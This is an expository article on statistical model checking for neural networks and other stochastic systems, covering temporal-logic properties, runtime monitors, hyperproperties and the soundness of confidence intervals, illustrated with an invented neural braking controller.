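# Statistical model checking of neural networks and stochastic learned systems

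## What statistical model checking is and what it assumes

Statistical model checking is a method for verifying systems whose behaviour is partly random. An engineer runs the system many times, checks whether each run satisfies a precisely stated property, and infers from the results how likely a run is to satisfy it, with a stated bound on the error. In classical model checking, an algorithm decides whether a mathematical model of a system meets a specification by covering every behaviour the model allows. The statistical variant uses a random sample of behaviours instead. Early users applied it to queueing networks, polling servers and protocols for sharing resources. Because the method does not require access to a system's internals, engineers now also apply it to systems that contain neural networks.

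Every statistical model checking tool combines a simulator, a monitor and a statistical algorithm (Legay, Delahaye and Bensalem, *Statistical Model Checking*, 2010). The simulator generates runs, also called traces. Each run is one finite execution of the system, recorded as a sequence of states or outputs. The monitor is a program that reads a run and reports whether it satisfies the property, so the property must be a condition that every run either satisfies or violates. Engineers often write the property in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about the order and timing of events. The statistical algorithm draws a conclusion from the monitor's reports.

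Once the monitor has reduced a run to a yes or a no, nothing else about that run enters the statistics. Let Xᵢ be 1 if run i violates the property and 0 if it satisfies it. Each Xᵢ is then a flip of the same biased coin, which statisticians call a Bernoulli trial, and the bias p is the failure probability: the unknown probability that a random run violates the property. The number of violations K in n independent runs follows the binomial distribution,

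Pr(K = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k of the n runs are the violations. The formula goes from a known p to the probability of the data. Statistical model checking has to go the other way, from an observed k to a statement about p. Much of the literature counts satisfying runs instead of violations, which changes nothing of substance, since the satisfaction probability is simply 1 − p.

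The running example is an invented car with a neural braking controller, a network that turns sensor readings into brake commands. In simulation, the car approaches a stationary obstacle. A run ends when the car stops or hits the obstacle, or after ten seconds. The property to check is that no collision occurs, and the requirement is that the collision probability be at most 0.02. The car collides in 12 of 1,000 independent runs.

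One might want to know the value of p, or only whether p meets the limit of 0.02. In *Statistical model checking*, Legay, Lukina and colleagues (2019) call estimating p the "quantitative" problem and comparing it with a threshold the "qualitative" one, though both concern numbers. An estimate of p needs a margin of error, usually a confidence interval, while a verdict on the threshold needs a bound on the probability that the verdict is wrong. The observed share of collisions, 0.012, provides neither by itself. A controller with p exactly 0.02 would average 20 collisions in 1,000 runs, but would have 12 or fewer in about 4 of every 100 such batches. A controller slightly worse than the requirement allows could therefore have produced the same result.

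Statistical model checking differs from ordinary simulation in that its answer comes with a guarantee. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) describe its core as Monte Carlo simulation, which is estimation from random samples. They call a procedure sound only if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level. This must hold for every possible value of the true probability p, because the engineer does not know p.

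### Early work

The field dates from 2002, when Younes and Simmons proposed a procedure for the threshold question in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*. The procedure was meant for systems whose state changes at separate instants, such as a queue that customers join and leave, and whose timing was too complicated for the numerical methods of the day. It needs only a way to generate sample runs, whatever the kind of model. The user sets alpha, the maximum probability of rejecting a true property, and beta, the maximum probability of accepting a false one. The procedure then draws runs one at a time until it has enough evidence, so the user can't know in advance how many runs it will need.

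Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, used estimation instead. Their algorithm computes the number of runs in advance from the precision and confidence the user wants, and they considered this predictability an advantage over Younes and Simmons's method.

Both approaches assume that an engineer can produce runs on demand. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004), in *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, considered a deployed system that the analyst can watch but not control. The analyst then has only a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot guarantee an error rate in advance. Their algorithm attaches a p-value to its answer, a measure of how easily such data could have arisen if the opposite answer were true, and it may also return "don't know". A year later Younes, in *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems*,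 corrected part of their procedure and advised anyone who can simulate the system to do so, because simulation on demand gives full control over the probability of a wrong result.

Sen and colleagues used "black box" to mean a system that the analyst cannot start at will. In work on neural networks, the phrase now usually means a system that one can run as often as one likes without looking inside. The braking controller is a black box in this weaker sense.

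### Where the randomness comes from

A trained neural network with fixed weights normally returns the same output whenever it receives the same input, so the randomness behind the probability p must come from somewhere else. For a controller, much of it comes from the environment, including the starting speed, the road surface and the behaviour of other drivers. Sensors also add noise. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) gives similar reasons for modelling robots stochastically, citing people and unknown obstacles in the surroundings as well as imperfect sensors and actuators. For an image classifier, the engineer supplies the randomness by drawing test images, or perturbations of an image, from a chosen input distribution. A language model usually adds randomness itself by picking each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a distribution it computes,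 so the same prompt can yield a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time.

Until the engineer has fixed all of these distributions, p does not refer to anything. Suppose that the braking simulator makes one road in ten wet, and that the controller collides in 0.5% of dry runs and 7.5% of wet ones. Then

p = 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.075 = 0.012,

which is within the limit. If three roads in ten are wet, the same sum gives 0.7 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.075 = 0.026, and the controller fails the requirement without a single weight having changed. "The controller's failure probability" is thus always shorthand for the failure probability of a controller together with a distribution of circumstances.

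A satisfaction probability can vary widely with the routes tested, so it means little without them. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, tested a neural driving controller that comes with the simulator MetaDrive. They ran it 1,000 times on each of seven kinds of route. One property forbids the car from staying below a slow-speed threshold for more than three consecutive steps. The controller satisfied it in 38% of runs on a route of curve, intersection, straight, intersection and curve, and in 98% on a straight road followed by one randomly chosen segment. The standard error at 1,000 runs is below 1.6 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. Route length does not fully explain it either, since the controller satisfied the property in 91.5% of runs on a straight road followed by a curve,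 an intersection and a roundabout in random order, but in only 43.1% on the shorter sequence of straight, roundabout and curve. The controller was not trained to satisfy this property, so the low figures do not measure how well it drives in general.

### Exact and worst-case verification

The older alternative is exact probabilistic model checking, which computes p from a model instead of estimating it. The engineer writes down the system's states and the probability of each transition between them, most simply as a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. An algorithm explores the states and solves equations for the probability that the property holds, so the answer has no sampling error. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol handled models with more than 10¹⁰ states, helped by the regular structure of such protocols.

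The number of states multiplies with every component added to the system, a problem known as state space explosion. Hérault and colleagues measured its effect on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which n processes compete for n shared resources. They compared their sampling tool with PRISM, an exact model checker, on one desktop computer.

| Philosophers | States | Sampling (seconds) | PRISM (seconds) |
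|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 770 | 35 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 2.73 × 10¹⁴ | 242 | 64 |
| 20 | 1.77 × 10¹⁹ | 387 | 137 |
| 25 | 1.14 × 10²⁴ | 531 | 2,470 |
| 30 | (out of memory) | 823 | (out of memory) |
| 100 | (out of memory) | 8,364 | (out of memory) |

For small systems, the exact method is faster and gives a stronger answer. The experiment checked whether some philosopher eventually eats with probability one, and sampling to a precision of 0.01 cannot distinguish a probability of one from 0.999. Sampling becomes the better choice somewhere between 20 and 25 philosophers. It also takes longer on larger systems, because runs grow from 20 steps to 148 and each step involves more processes. The number of runs is the same in every row, about 950,000 by the formula that Hérault and colleagues used.

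PRISM now includes a simulator too, and its manual page *Statistical Model Checking* recommends sampling for very large models because the simulator works from the model's description and never constructs the full state space. Models of learned systems are usually this large. If the state of the braking simulation includes a camera image of only 64 by 64 grey pixels with 256 levels each, the image alone can take about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ values. An engineer can sometimes avoid the problem by simplifying the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026), for example, treats a network's token-by-token generation as a Markov chain and discards improbable branches, with a bound on the resulting error. This method requires the network's token probabilities, whereas sampling requires only its outputs.

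Worst-case verification of neural networks tries to prove that an output condition holds for every input in a specified set, or to find a counterexample, and involves no probabilities. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the annual contest among such tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks in its benchmarks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and the largest is an image classifier. Architecture matters as much as size in determining what can be verified. The vision transformers in one benchmark, which share their basic design with language models, have only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers because the benchmark's designers shrank them to make verification feasible. The tools also mostly analyse a single pass through a network. Verifying a controller over time requires a mathematical description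 of the system it controls, and one benchmark on the stability of a small flying drone uses a shallow network in place of the drone's physics.

A proof over all permitted inputs is stronger than any result from a sample, and it is appropriate when an attacker chooses the input, since an attacker does not draw from the engineer's distribution. It would not help with the braking requirement, because the twelve collisions in simulation already prove that collisions are possible, and the requirement allows a collision rate of up to 2%.

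Sampling treats the controller as a black box. It also needs very little memory, because the tool can check a run, update two counters and discard the run before starting the next one. Sen and colleagues' tool is an exception, as it stores all its recorded runs. Runs can proceed in parallel, and Hérault and colleagues found that doubling the number of machines halved the computing time. The formulas for n do not depend on network size, so a larger network adds computing time only by making each run slower.

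Statistical model checking gives up certainty and some precision. Even a correct procedure sometimes gives a wrong answer, and a property that held in every run may still fail in the next. High precision requires many runs, because halving the margin of error roughly quadruples the number needed. If each run took a second, as a driving simulation easily could, the 950,000 runs of the philosophers experiment would take eleven days on one machine. But Hérault and colleagues set an extreme confidence level, allowing only a one in 10¹⁰ chance of error, and later methods need far fewer runs for the same guarantee.

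### The three assumptions

The binomial formula and every guarantee so far assume that the runs are independent, that they all come from the same distribution, and that the monitor is correct.

The runs must be independent of one another, but the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way. Independence requires fresh random numbers for each run and a simulator that carries nothing over from the previous run. If a seeding error made the 1,000 braking runs just 100 runs repeated ten times each, they would provide only as much evidence as 100 runs.

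It makes sense to speak of a single p only if all runs come from the same distribution. An engineer who retrains the controller halfway through, or adds especially dangerous situations found by a separate search, is no longer sampling from one distribution. Leaving runs out can also break this assumption. Younes gives the example of a system that reaches a goal within 100 time units with probability 0.63, where the requirement is at least 0.9. If every recording stops just before time 50, about 39 runs in 100 show the goal reached and the other 61 remain undecided. An analyst who drops the undecided runs has 39 successes out of 39 and wrongly concludes, with a p-value of 0.016, that the system meets the requirement.

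The monitor's verdicts must also be correct. Younes and Simmons's basic guarantee assumes that verdicts are free of error, and they need a modified test when verdicts are uncertain. Even small error rates matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose the braking controller's true failure probability is 0.012, and the monitor catches every collision but also reports one in 1% of safe runs. The reported rate then approaches 0.012 + 0.988 × 0.01, or about 0.022, which is above the limit. More runs make this estimate more precise but don't correct the error.

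## Writing the property and judging each run

The braking requirement is that the car must not hit the obstacle. It must be written so that a monitoring program can decide from a finite recorded run whether it holds. No finite run can confirm that the car never hits the obstacle, because a collision could still happen after the run ends. Most properties in statistical model checking therefore have a time limit, such as no collision within ten seconds. The limit also determines how long to simulate. Budde and colleagues note that a property about the first c steps needs runs of c steps. Some tools, including Plasma Lab and SMC Storm, require such a limit.

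### Bounded linear temporal logic

Bounded linear temporal logic (BLTL) is a common notation for properties with time limits. Kim, Kim and Kim, in *Statistical Model Checking for Safety Critical Hybrid Systems*, build its formulas from comparisons between a variable and a number, such as "speed ≥ 20". The words "not", "and" and "or" (¬, ∧, ∨) combine the comparisons, and a single operator, until, brings in time. The formula φ U≤t ψ is true at a given moment if ψ becomes true within t time units and φ holds at every step before that. Two abbreviations cover most practical needs:

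- F≤t φ ("eventually") stands for true U≤t φ. It means that φ holds at some moment within the next t time units.
- G≤t φ ("always") stands for ¬F≤t ¬φ. It means that φ holds at every moment of the next t time units.

Each time window starts at the moment of evaluation, so operators can be nested. Kim and colleagues tested a fuel controller for a car engine, which must not cut the fuel for a full second at any time in the first 100 seconds, because the engine would stop. Their formula is ¬F≤100 G≤1 (fuelrate = 0). The inner part, G≤1 (fuelrate = 0), is true at any moment that begins a full second without fuel, and the outer part, ¬F≤100, requires that no such moment occur in the first 100 seconds. A run must last 101 seconds to settle this formula, since the cut could begin at second 100. In general, the required length is the largest sum of time limits along any chain of nested operators,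 a rule that *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) gives for a related logic.

For the braking car, let d be the gap to the obstacle in metres and v the speed in metres per second. The requirement becomes

G≤10 (d > 0).

Some runs end early because the car has stopped. The monitor can extend their last state to second ten, since neither the car nor the obstacle will move again.

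A car that creeps towards the obstacle for ten seconds without arriving satisfies this formula. An engineer who also wants the car to stop might write (d > 0) U≤10 (v = 0), meaning that the gap stays positive until the car is at rest. But a crash can satisfy that formula under Kim and colleagues' definition, where the left-hand condition has to hold only before the right-hand one becomes true. If the simulator sets a crashed car's speed to zero, then v = 0 at the moment of impact, and the gap was positive at every earlier step. In *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the left-hand condition must also hold when the right-hand one becomes true, so the same crash violates the formula. Writing (d > 0) U≤10 (v = 0 ∧ d > 0) gives the intended verdict under both definitions.

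### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends an earlier timed logic to quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or temperature. Its operators have a time interval instead of a single limit, so F[2,5] φ means φ holds at some moment between two and five time units from now. The braking requirement changes little and becomes G[0,10] (d > 0).

The main addition is a robustness value, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and whose size gives the margin. One computes it from the innermost comparisons outwards. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) treats "always" as a long "and" over all the moments in the window, and "eventually" as a long "or", which explains the pattern in the rules:

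| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| x < c | c − x |
| ¬φ | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each moment in the window, the smaller of ψ's value there and φ's lowest value up to then; the result is the largest of these |

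Suppose that the engineer adds a slow-down rule: whenever the gap is below 5 metres, the speed must fall below 2 metres per second within two seconds. In STL this is

G[0,8] (d < 5 → F[0,2] (v < 2)).

The outer window ends at 8 because 8 + 2 = 10, the length of a run. The arrow means "if … then", and "if A then B" is the same as "not A, or B". The robustness of the part in brackets is therefore the larger of d − 5 and the best value of 2 − v over the next two seconds. Here is one run, sampled once a second, in which the car comes to rest after five seconds:

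| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap d (m) | 34 | 20.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Speed v (m/s) | 15 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| d − 5 | 29 | 15.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −3 | −3.5 |
| Best 2 − v within 2 s | −6 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Larger of the two | 29 | 15.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The robustness of the no-collision formula is the smallest gap, 1.5, so the run satisfies it. The robustness of the slow-down rule is the smallest number in the bottom row, 2, so the run satisfies that too. At second 3 the gap is already below 5 metres and the car is still too fast, but one second later it has slowed enough.

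*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) describes robustness as how much one can disturb a signal before the verdict changes. This is exactly true for the no-collision formula, where an error of less than 1.5 metres in every recorded gap would not change the verdict. The 2 in the bottom row is harder to interpret because that row mixes metres with metres per second. Engineers must rescale the variables before comparing such numbers.

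A robustness of exactly zero does not show whether a run satisfies the property. The braking simulator can easily produce this value because it ends a run at the moment of impact, when the gap d is zero. The monitor should then evaluate the comparison d > 0 directly, which is false, so the run is a violation.

Robustness helps identify near misses among the satisfying runs and guides falsification, the deliberate search for a violating run. The estimate of p does not use robustness, and it must exclude runs found through falsification.

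### How a monitor reads a run

A monitor can read the complete record after the run ends, as the table did, or read the run while the simulator produces it. The second approach usually involves translating the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the run one step at a time. At each step, the automaton checks which of the formula's comparisons are true and moves to its next state based on the result.

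For the slow-down rule with one-second steps, the automaton only needs to track how long the oldest unmet demand has been waiting. Its states are "nothing pending", "waiting since this step", "waiting since the previous step" and "violated", and it also has a counter for the eight-second window. On the run above, it stays in "nothing pending" until second 3, when the gap is 4.5 metres and the speed is 4, so it moves to "waiting since this step". At second 4 the speed is 1, so it returns to "nothing pending". If the car had still been too fast at seconds 4 and 5, the automaton would have ended in "violated".

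An automaton of this kind can often give a verdict before the run ends. Until then it returns "unknown", which *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) lists as a third verdict beside true and false. The property determines which verdict can come early. Every violation of a safety property, such as "always d > 0", can be detected after finitely many steps, and no later step can undo it. The same holds for every satisfaction of a co-safety property, such as "eventually v = 0". A monitor for a safety property can therefore stop a simulation at the first violation but must follow a satisfying run to the time limit. This saves little simulation time for a good controller, since nearly all of its runs satisfy the property. The braking simulation saves much more by ending when the car has stopped, a rule based on knowledge of the car rather than on the formula.

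Stopping a run early does not harm the statistics as long as the verdict is certain, but the verdicts in Younes's truncated recordings were uncertain.

For unfinished runs, *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) defines an interval that contains every robustness value the completed run could still have. Three seconds into the example run, the smallest gap so far is 4.5 metres, so the final robustness of the no-collision formula can be anything up to 4.5. Computing these intervals takes much longer than reaching a true-or-false verdict. In *mstlo*, Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) timed their monitoring library on a formula much like the slow-down rule, with windows of 1,000 and 100 seconds. On a laptop, early verdicts took about 0.27 microseconds per sample and intervals took 469 microseconds. Statistical model checking needs only the verdicts, and the time spent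 computing them is negligible compared with the time a driving simulation takes.

### Properties with no time limit

Some properties have no time limit, such as the requirement that a protocol eventually deliver a message. If a run reaches the goal, the monitor can report success and stop. A run that has not reached it is harder to judge, because the simulator needs a rule for when to stop.

In a Markov chain with finitely many states, the checker can stop a run once it is trapped, meaning that it has entered a set of states that it will keep revisiting and can never leave. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) detects traps from the run itself, given only a lower bound on the chain's transition probabilities. Suppose the bound is 0.01 and a run has been moving back and forth between two states. If either state had an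 exit, the run would take it with probability at least 0.01 on each visit. The probability of missing that exit on 500 visits is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so after about 500 visits to each state, we can be 99% confident that there is no exit.

A run may pass through several sets that look like traps before it reaches a real one, and each adds a chance of error. Daca and colleagues therefore require more visits for each new candidate. To keep the total error of a run below 0.001 in this example, they would require 757 visits to each state of the first candidate and 826 to each state of the second. The permitted error halves with each candidate, so the total stays below 0.001 however many there are. When the goal is simply to reach some state, the only mistake is to give up on a run that would have succeeded, and the estimate is too low by at most 0.001.

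The method did well on most of their benchmarks. On a Bluetooth model with more than 569,000 states it took 5 seconds, while exact model checking ran out of time. But the method ran out of time on a 39-state chain built to contain many false traps, which exact model checking solved in 2 seconds. Budde and colleagues add that the simulator must store visited states, which gives up the low memory use that makes sampling attractive. They observe that in most published models each trap is a single state, which is much easier to recognise.

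None of this transfers well to the braking controller. Nobody knows the smallest transition probability of the simulation, and with continuous speeds and camera images, a run hardly ever visits the same state twice. The practical alternative is a generous time limit. This changes the question slightly, because the probability that the car stops within a minute is a lower bound on the probability that it ever stops.

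### Probability operators inside formulas

An engineer might also want to limit how often the car gets into danger, even if it escapes. One such requirement is that, with probability at least 0.98, a run never enters a state from which a collision is more likely than not. This requirement has one probability inside another. The engineer cannot tell from a single run whether a state was dangerous, and must start many new simulations from that state to test the inner probability.

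Each inner test can be wrong, and its errors blur the outer verdict. Legay and colleagues, in their 2010 overview, report a theorem by Younes on how much. A statistical test cannot separate probabilities that are arbitrarily close together, so the user sets an indifference region, a band around the threshold within which the error guarantees do not apply. Let the band run from 0.97 to 0.99, and let e be the probability that the inner tests misjudge a run. If at least 99% of runs are truly acceptable, the share that appears acceptable is at least 0.99 × (1 − e). If at most 97% are, the share that appears acceptable can be as high as 1 − 0.03 × (1 − e). The outer test has to tell these two numbers apart:

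| Inner error e | Apparent share, good system | Apparent share, bad system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9900 | 0.9700 | 0.0200 |
| 0.001 | 0.9890 | 0.9700 | 0.0190 |
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.9703 | 0.0098 |
| 0.02 | 0.9702 | 0.9706 | none |

Suppose the true probability is 2 percentage points from the threshold, and let e be the chance that the inner tests misjudge a run. If e is 1%, it halves that difference, which roughly quadruples the number of outer runs needed. If e is 2%, no number of outer runs guarantees the right verdict. The inner tests must be very accurate because e covers all the tests in a run together. With 100 states to judge, each test can have an error of only about e/100.

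If 1,000 outer runs each contain 100 states, and each state needs 1,000 inner runs, the total is 100 million simulations. According to Legay and colleagues, this number grows exponentially with the number of nested tests. The theorem applies only if the current state determines the probabilities of everything that follows. If a neural controller keeps a memory of earlier inputs, the simulator has to save and restore that memory along with the car's position and speed.

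### Properties that compare runs

Other requirements concern how runs relate to each other. For instance, a password checker should not take noticeably longer for one secret than for another, because an attacker could then learn the secret by timing the checker. No single run can violate this requirement. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties, and many come from security.

Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, gave a logic for hyperproperties, HyperPCTL*, whose formulas can refer to several runs by name. The simplest formulas need only a small change to the usual procedure: runs are drawn in pairs, and the monitor checks and counts pairs instead of single runs. For the braking car, one could estimate how often two runs with the same starting speed, but different sensor noise, end within a metre of each other. A thousand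 runs, drawn as matched pairs, give 500 independent pairs. Reusing each run in several pairs would give more comparisons, but they would no longer be independent.

Formulas that compare two probabilities are harder to check. Wang and colleagues treat the two unknown probabilities as a point in a square and test which side of a boundary the point lies on. The indifference region becomes a strip along that boundary. Their sequential test draws runs until the evidence suffices, with target error rates of 1%. They tried it on a chat server whose login time was known to depend on its secret key. The test confirmed this leak in all 100 repetitions of every setting, with average sample sizes between about 370 and 6,200. It also found a leak in a program with 100 parallel threads and at least 100! (about 10¹⁵⁸) states, using about 650 samples and half a second.

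Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, replace the yes-or-no judgement with a number. They point out that requiring a password checker to reveal nothing is useless, because even rejecting a wrong guess reveals something. Their logic can instead express the attacker's probability of success with the best possible guess, which is a maximum over guesses of an average over users' passwords. Estimating the average is a standard problem. To estimate the maximum, they use the largest sampled values to fit a curve to the tail of the distribution, then take the point where the curve ends.

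Errors in nested estimates again carry over to the estimates outside them. Ahmadian and Torfah divide the tolerance equally among the levels. At each level, they reserve half of the permitted failure probability for that level's own sampling and spread the other half over all the estimates below it. The inner estimates therefore need many samples. With a tolerance of 0.02 and 95% confidence, the password example took 17 million samples for 10,000 possible passwords and 37 million for 10¹². The estimates were 0.188 and 0.052, close to the true values of 0.185 and 0.050. However, the error bound for the maximum relies on approximations that become exact only as the sample size approaches infinity, so it does not meet Budde and colleagues' definition of soundness.

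### Formulas that do not mean what their author intended

All of these methods check the formula as written. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to translate English requirements into formulas. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds a vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote

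F[0,30] ((v > 100) → G[0,20] (v > 100)).

Every possible run satisfies this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, as it is for a parked car, the "if" part is false at that moment, which makes the implication true. If the speed is above 100 throughout those 30 seconds, it is above 100 for the first 20, so the implication is true at the start. Replacing the arrow with "and" fixes the formula.

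Software can detect an always-true formula without running the system. Vacuous satisfaction is harder to detect because it depends on the runs. A run satisfies an "if … then" property vacuously when the "if" part never occurs. For example, the slow-down rule applies only when the gap falls below 5 metres, so a car that always stops 8 metres away satisfies it vacuously. Suppose that the gap falls below 5 metres in only 40 of 1,000 runs, and that the car slows down in time in 30 of those. Ten runs violate the formula, so the monitor reports a satisfaction rate of 99%. But the car obeyed the rule in only 75% of the runs where it applied, and that estimate comes from just 40 runs. Dokhanchi and colleagues provide an algorithm that flags vacuous runs during testing. Even without it, an engineer can count the runs in which the "if" part occurs and report that number beside the satisfaction rate.

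Careful reading does not reliably catch a wrong formula. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people STL specifications for a team in a simple game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that met the specification would win. Participants averaged 45% correct, while guessing among the three possible answers would have given a third. They tended to call specifications valid whether or not they were. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were often overconfident. Presenting the formula as English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. Predicting every plan that a formula allows is harder than judging one run, so the result may overstate the problem for monitors.

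An engineer can test a monitor like any other program, by running it on a few invented runs whose correct verdicts are obvious. For the braking car, a single run that ends in a crash would have exposed the faulty "until" formula.

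## Estimating a failure probability from a fixed number of runs

An engineer can estimate p by fixing the number of runs n in advance, completing all of them, and reporting the observed share of violations, p̂ = K/n, with an interval around it. The Hoeffding bound gives this interval in a one-line formula but requires many runs. The Clopper-Pearson interval requires far fewer, though evaluating it takes a computer.

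### The Hoeffding bound

The bound limits how often the observed share can differ from p by ε or more. Consider overestimates first. For any positive number s, the event p̂ − p ≥ ε is the same as the event exp(s(K − np)) ≥ exp(snε). By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity with average A reaches a level L with probability at most A/L. Because the runs are independent, the average of exp(s(K − np)) is a product of n identical factors, one per run, and each factor is at most exp(s²/8). Therefore

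Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(ns²/8 − snε).

The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Underestimates obey the same limit, so an error of at least ε in either direction has probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Let δ be 1 minus the confidence level. Setting 2 exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Okamoto proved the inequality for yes-or-no trials in 1959, and Hoeffding extended it to other bounded quantities in 1963. It goes by either name, and sometimes by Chernoff's.

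At 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, the formula gives ln(40)/0.0002 = 18,444.4, so the engineer needs 18,445 runs. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence roughly doubles n, while halving ε quadruples it. Hérault and colleagues used a version of the formula with a constant eight times as large, so the dining philosophers experiment required 950,000 runs instead of about 119,000.

For the braking controller, n is already fixed at 1,000, so one solves for ε instead:

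ε = √(ln(40)/2,000) ≈ 0.043.

The interval is 0.012 ± 0.043, or 0 to 0.055 without the impossible negative values. The margin is more than three times the estimate, and the interval is too wide to show whether the system meets a requirement of 0.02. It is this wide because the formula has to hold for every p, including p = 0.5, where the verdicts vary most. Their variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.012 at p = 0.012, and the formula does not take this lower variance into account.

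### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson's method, from 1934, works directly with the binomial distribution. Suppose that k of n runs violate the property. The upper end of the interval, p_U, is the failure probability at which k or fewer violations would have had a probability of only δ/2. The lower end, p_L, is the one at which k or more violations would have had that probability:

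Σ C(n, i) · p_Uⁱ · (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ/2, summing over i from 0 to k,

Σ C(n, i) · p_Lⁱ · (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ/2, summing over i from k to n.

The upper end of the interval falls below the true p only when the number of violations is so small that, under the true p, a count that low or lower has probability less than δ/2. All such counts together have probability less than δ/2. By the same argument, the lower end falls above p with probability less than δ/2. The interval therefore misses p with probability at most δ, for every p and every n.

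Software rarely solves these sums directly, because they are equivalent to quantiles of the Beta distribution, a standard distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1. If B(q; a, b) is the point below which the Beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q, then

p_L = B(δ/2; k, n − k + 1) and p_U = B(1 − δ/2; k + 1, n − k).

When k = 0 the lower end is 0, and when k = n the upper end is 1. For 12 collisions in 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, the interval runs from B(0.025; 12, 989) = 0.0062 to B(0.975; 13, 988) = 0.0209. Its half-width is 0.0073, about a sixth of Hoeffding's.

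The Clopper-Pearson interval is never wider than Hoeffding's. If a value of p exceeds the observed share of violations by more than Hoeffding's ε, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of k or fewer violations is below δ/2, so the Clopper-Pearson rule excludes that value.

Planning the number of runs takes one more step, because the interval's width now depends on how many runs fail. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, prove that the interval is widest when exactly half the runs fail. An engineer can therefore search for the smallest n that keeps the half-width in that case to at most ε. For 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, Budde and colleagues obtain 9,701 runs, just over half the 18,445 that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

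### One-sided bounds

The two-sided interval for the braking controller contains 0.02, so it does not establish whether the controller meets the requirement. A controller with p exactly 0.02 would do at least this well in 3.8% of batches. The interval's upper limit would fall below 0.02 only if that share were below 2.5%, because the two-sided method splits the permitted 5% error equally between underestimates and overestimates of p.

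However, the requirement limits p only from above, so an engineer can assign the whole 5% error probability to the upper bound. The bound is then B(0.95; 13, 988) = 0.0194, which is below 0.02, so the controller meets the requirement at 95% confidence.

Both calculations are valid, but the engineer has to choose between them before seeing the data. Suppose she plans a two-sided interval but switches to the one-sided bound whenever the interval contains 0.02. If the true p is just above 0.02, the one-sided bound falls below 0.02 up to 5% of the time, and she wrongly accepts the controller. Up to another 2.5% of the time, so many runs fail that she reports the two-sided interval and it lies entirely above the true p. Her actual confidence level may therefore be as low as 92.5%, not the 95% she states. For a safety requirement, the natural choice is to commit to the upper bound from the start.

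### Why the textbook intervals are unsound

Most introductory courses teach a different interval, named after Wald:

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 1.645 for 90%. It treats the number of violations as if it followed a bell curve, an approximation that improves as n grows. For the braking controller it gives 0.0053 to 0.0187. An engineer who used it would declare the requirement met, even with a two-sided interval.

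Budde and colleagues calculate exactly how often such an interval contains the true failure probability p. They fix n, the confidence level and p, then compute the interval for every possible number of violations from 0 to n. The coverage is the sum of the binomial probabilities of the numbers whose intervals contain p. They did this across the range of p for 50 runs at 90% confidence, and the Wald interval's coverage was below 90% for many values of p.

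If p = 0.02, a batch of 50 runs contains no violations with probability 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.364. The estimated variance is then zero, so the Wald interval shrinks to the single point 0 and misses p. The interval also misses p when there are five or more violations, which has probability 0.003. The coverage is therefore 1 − 0.364 − 0.003, or about 63%.

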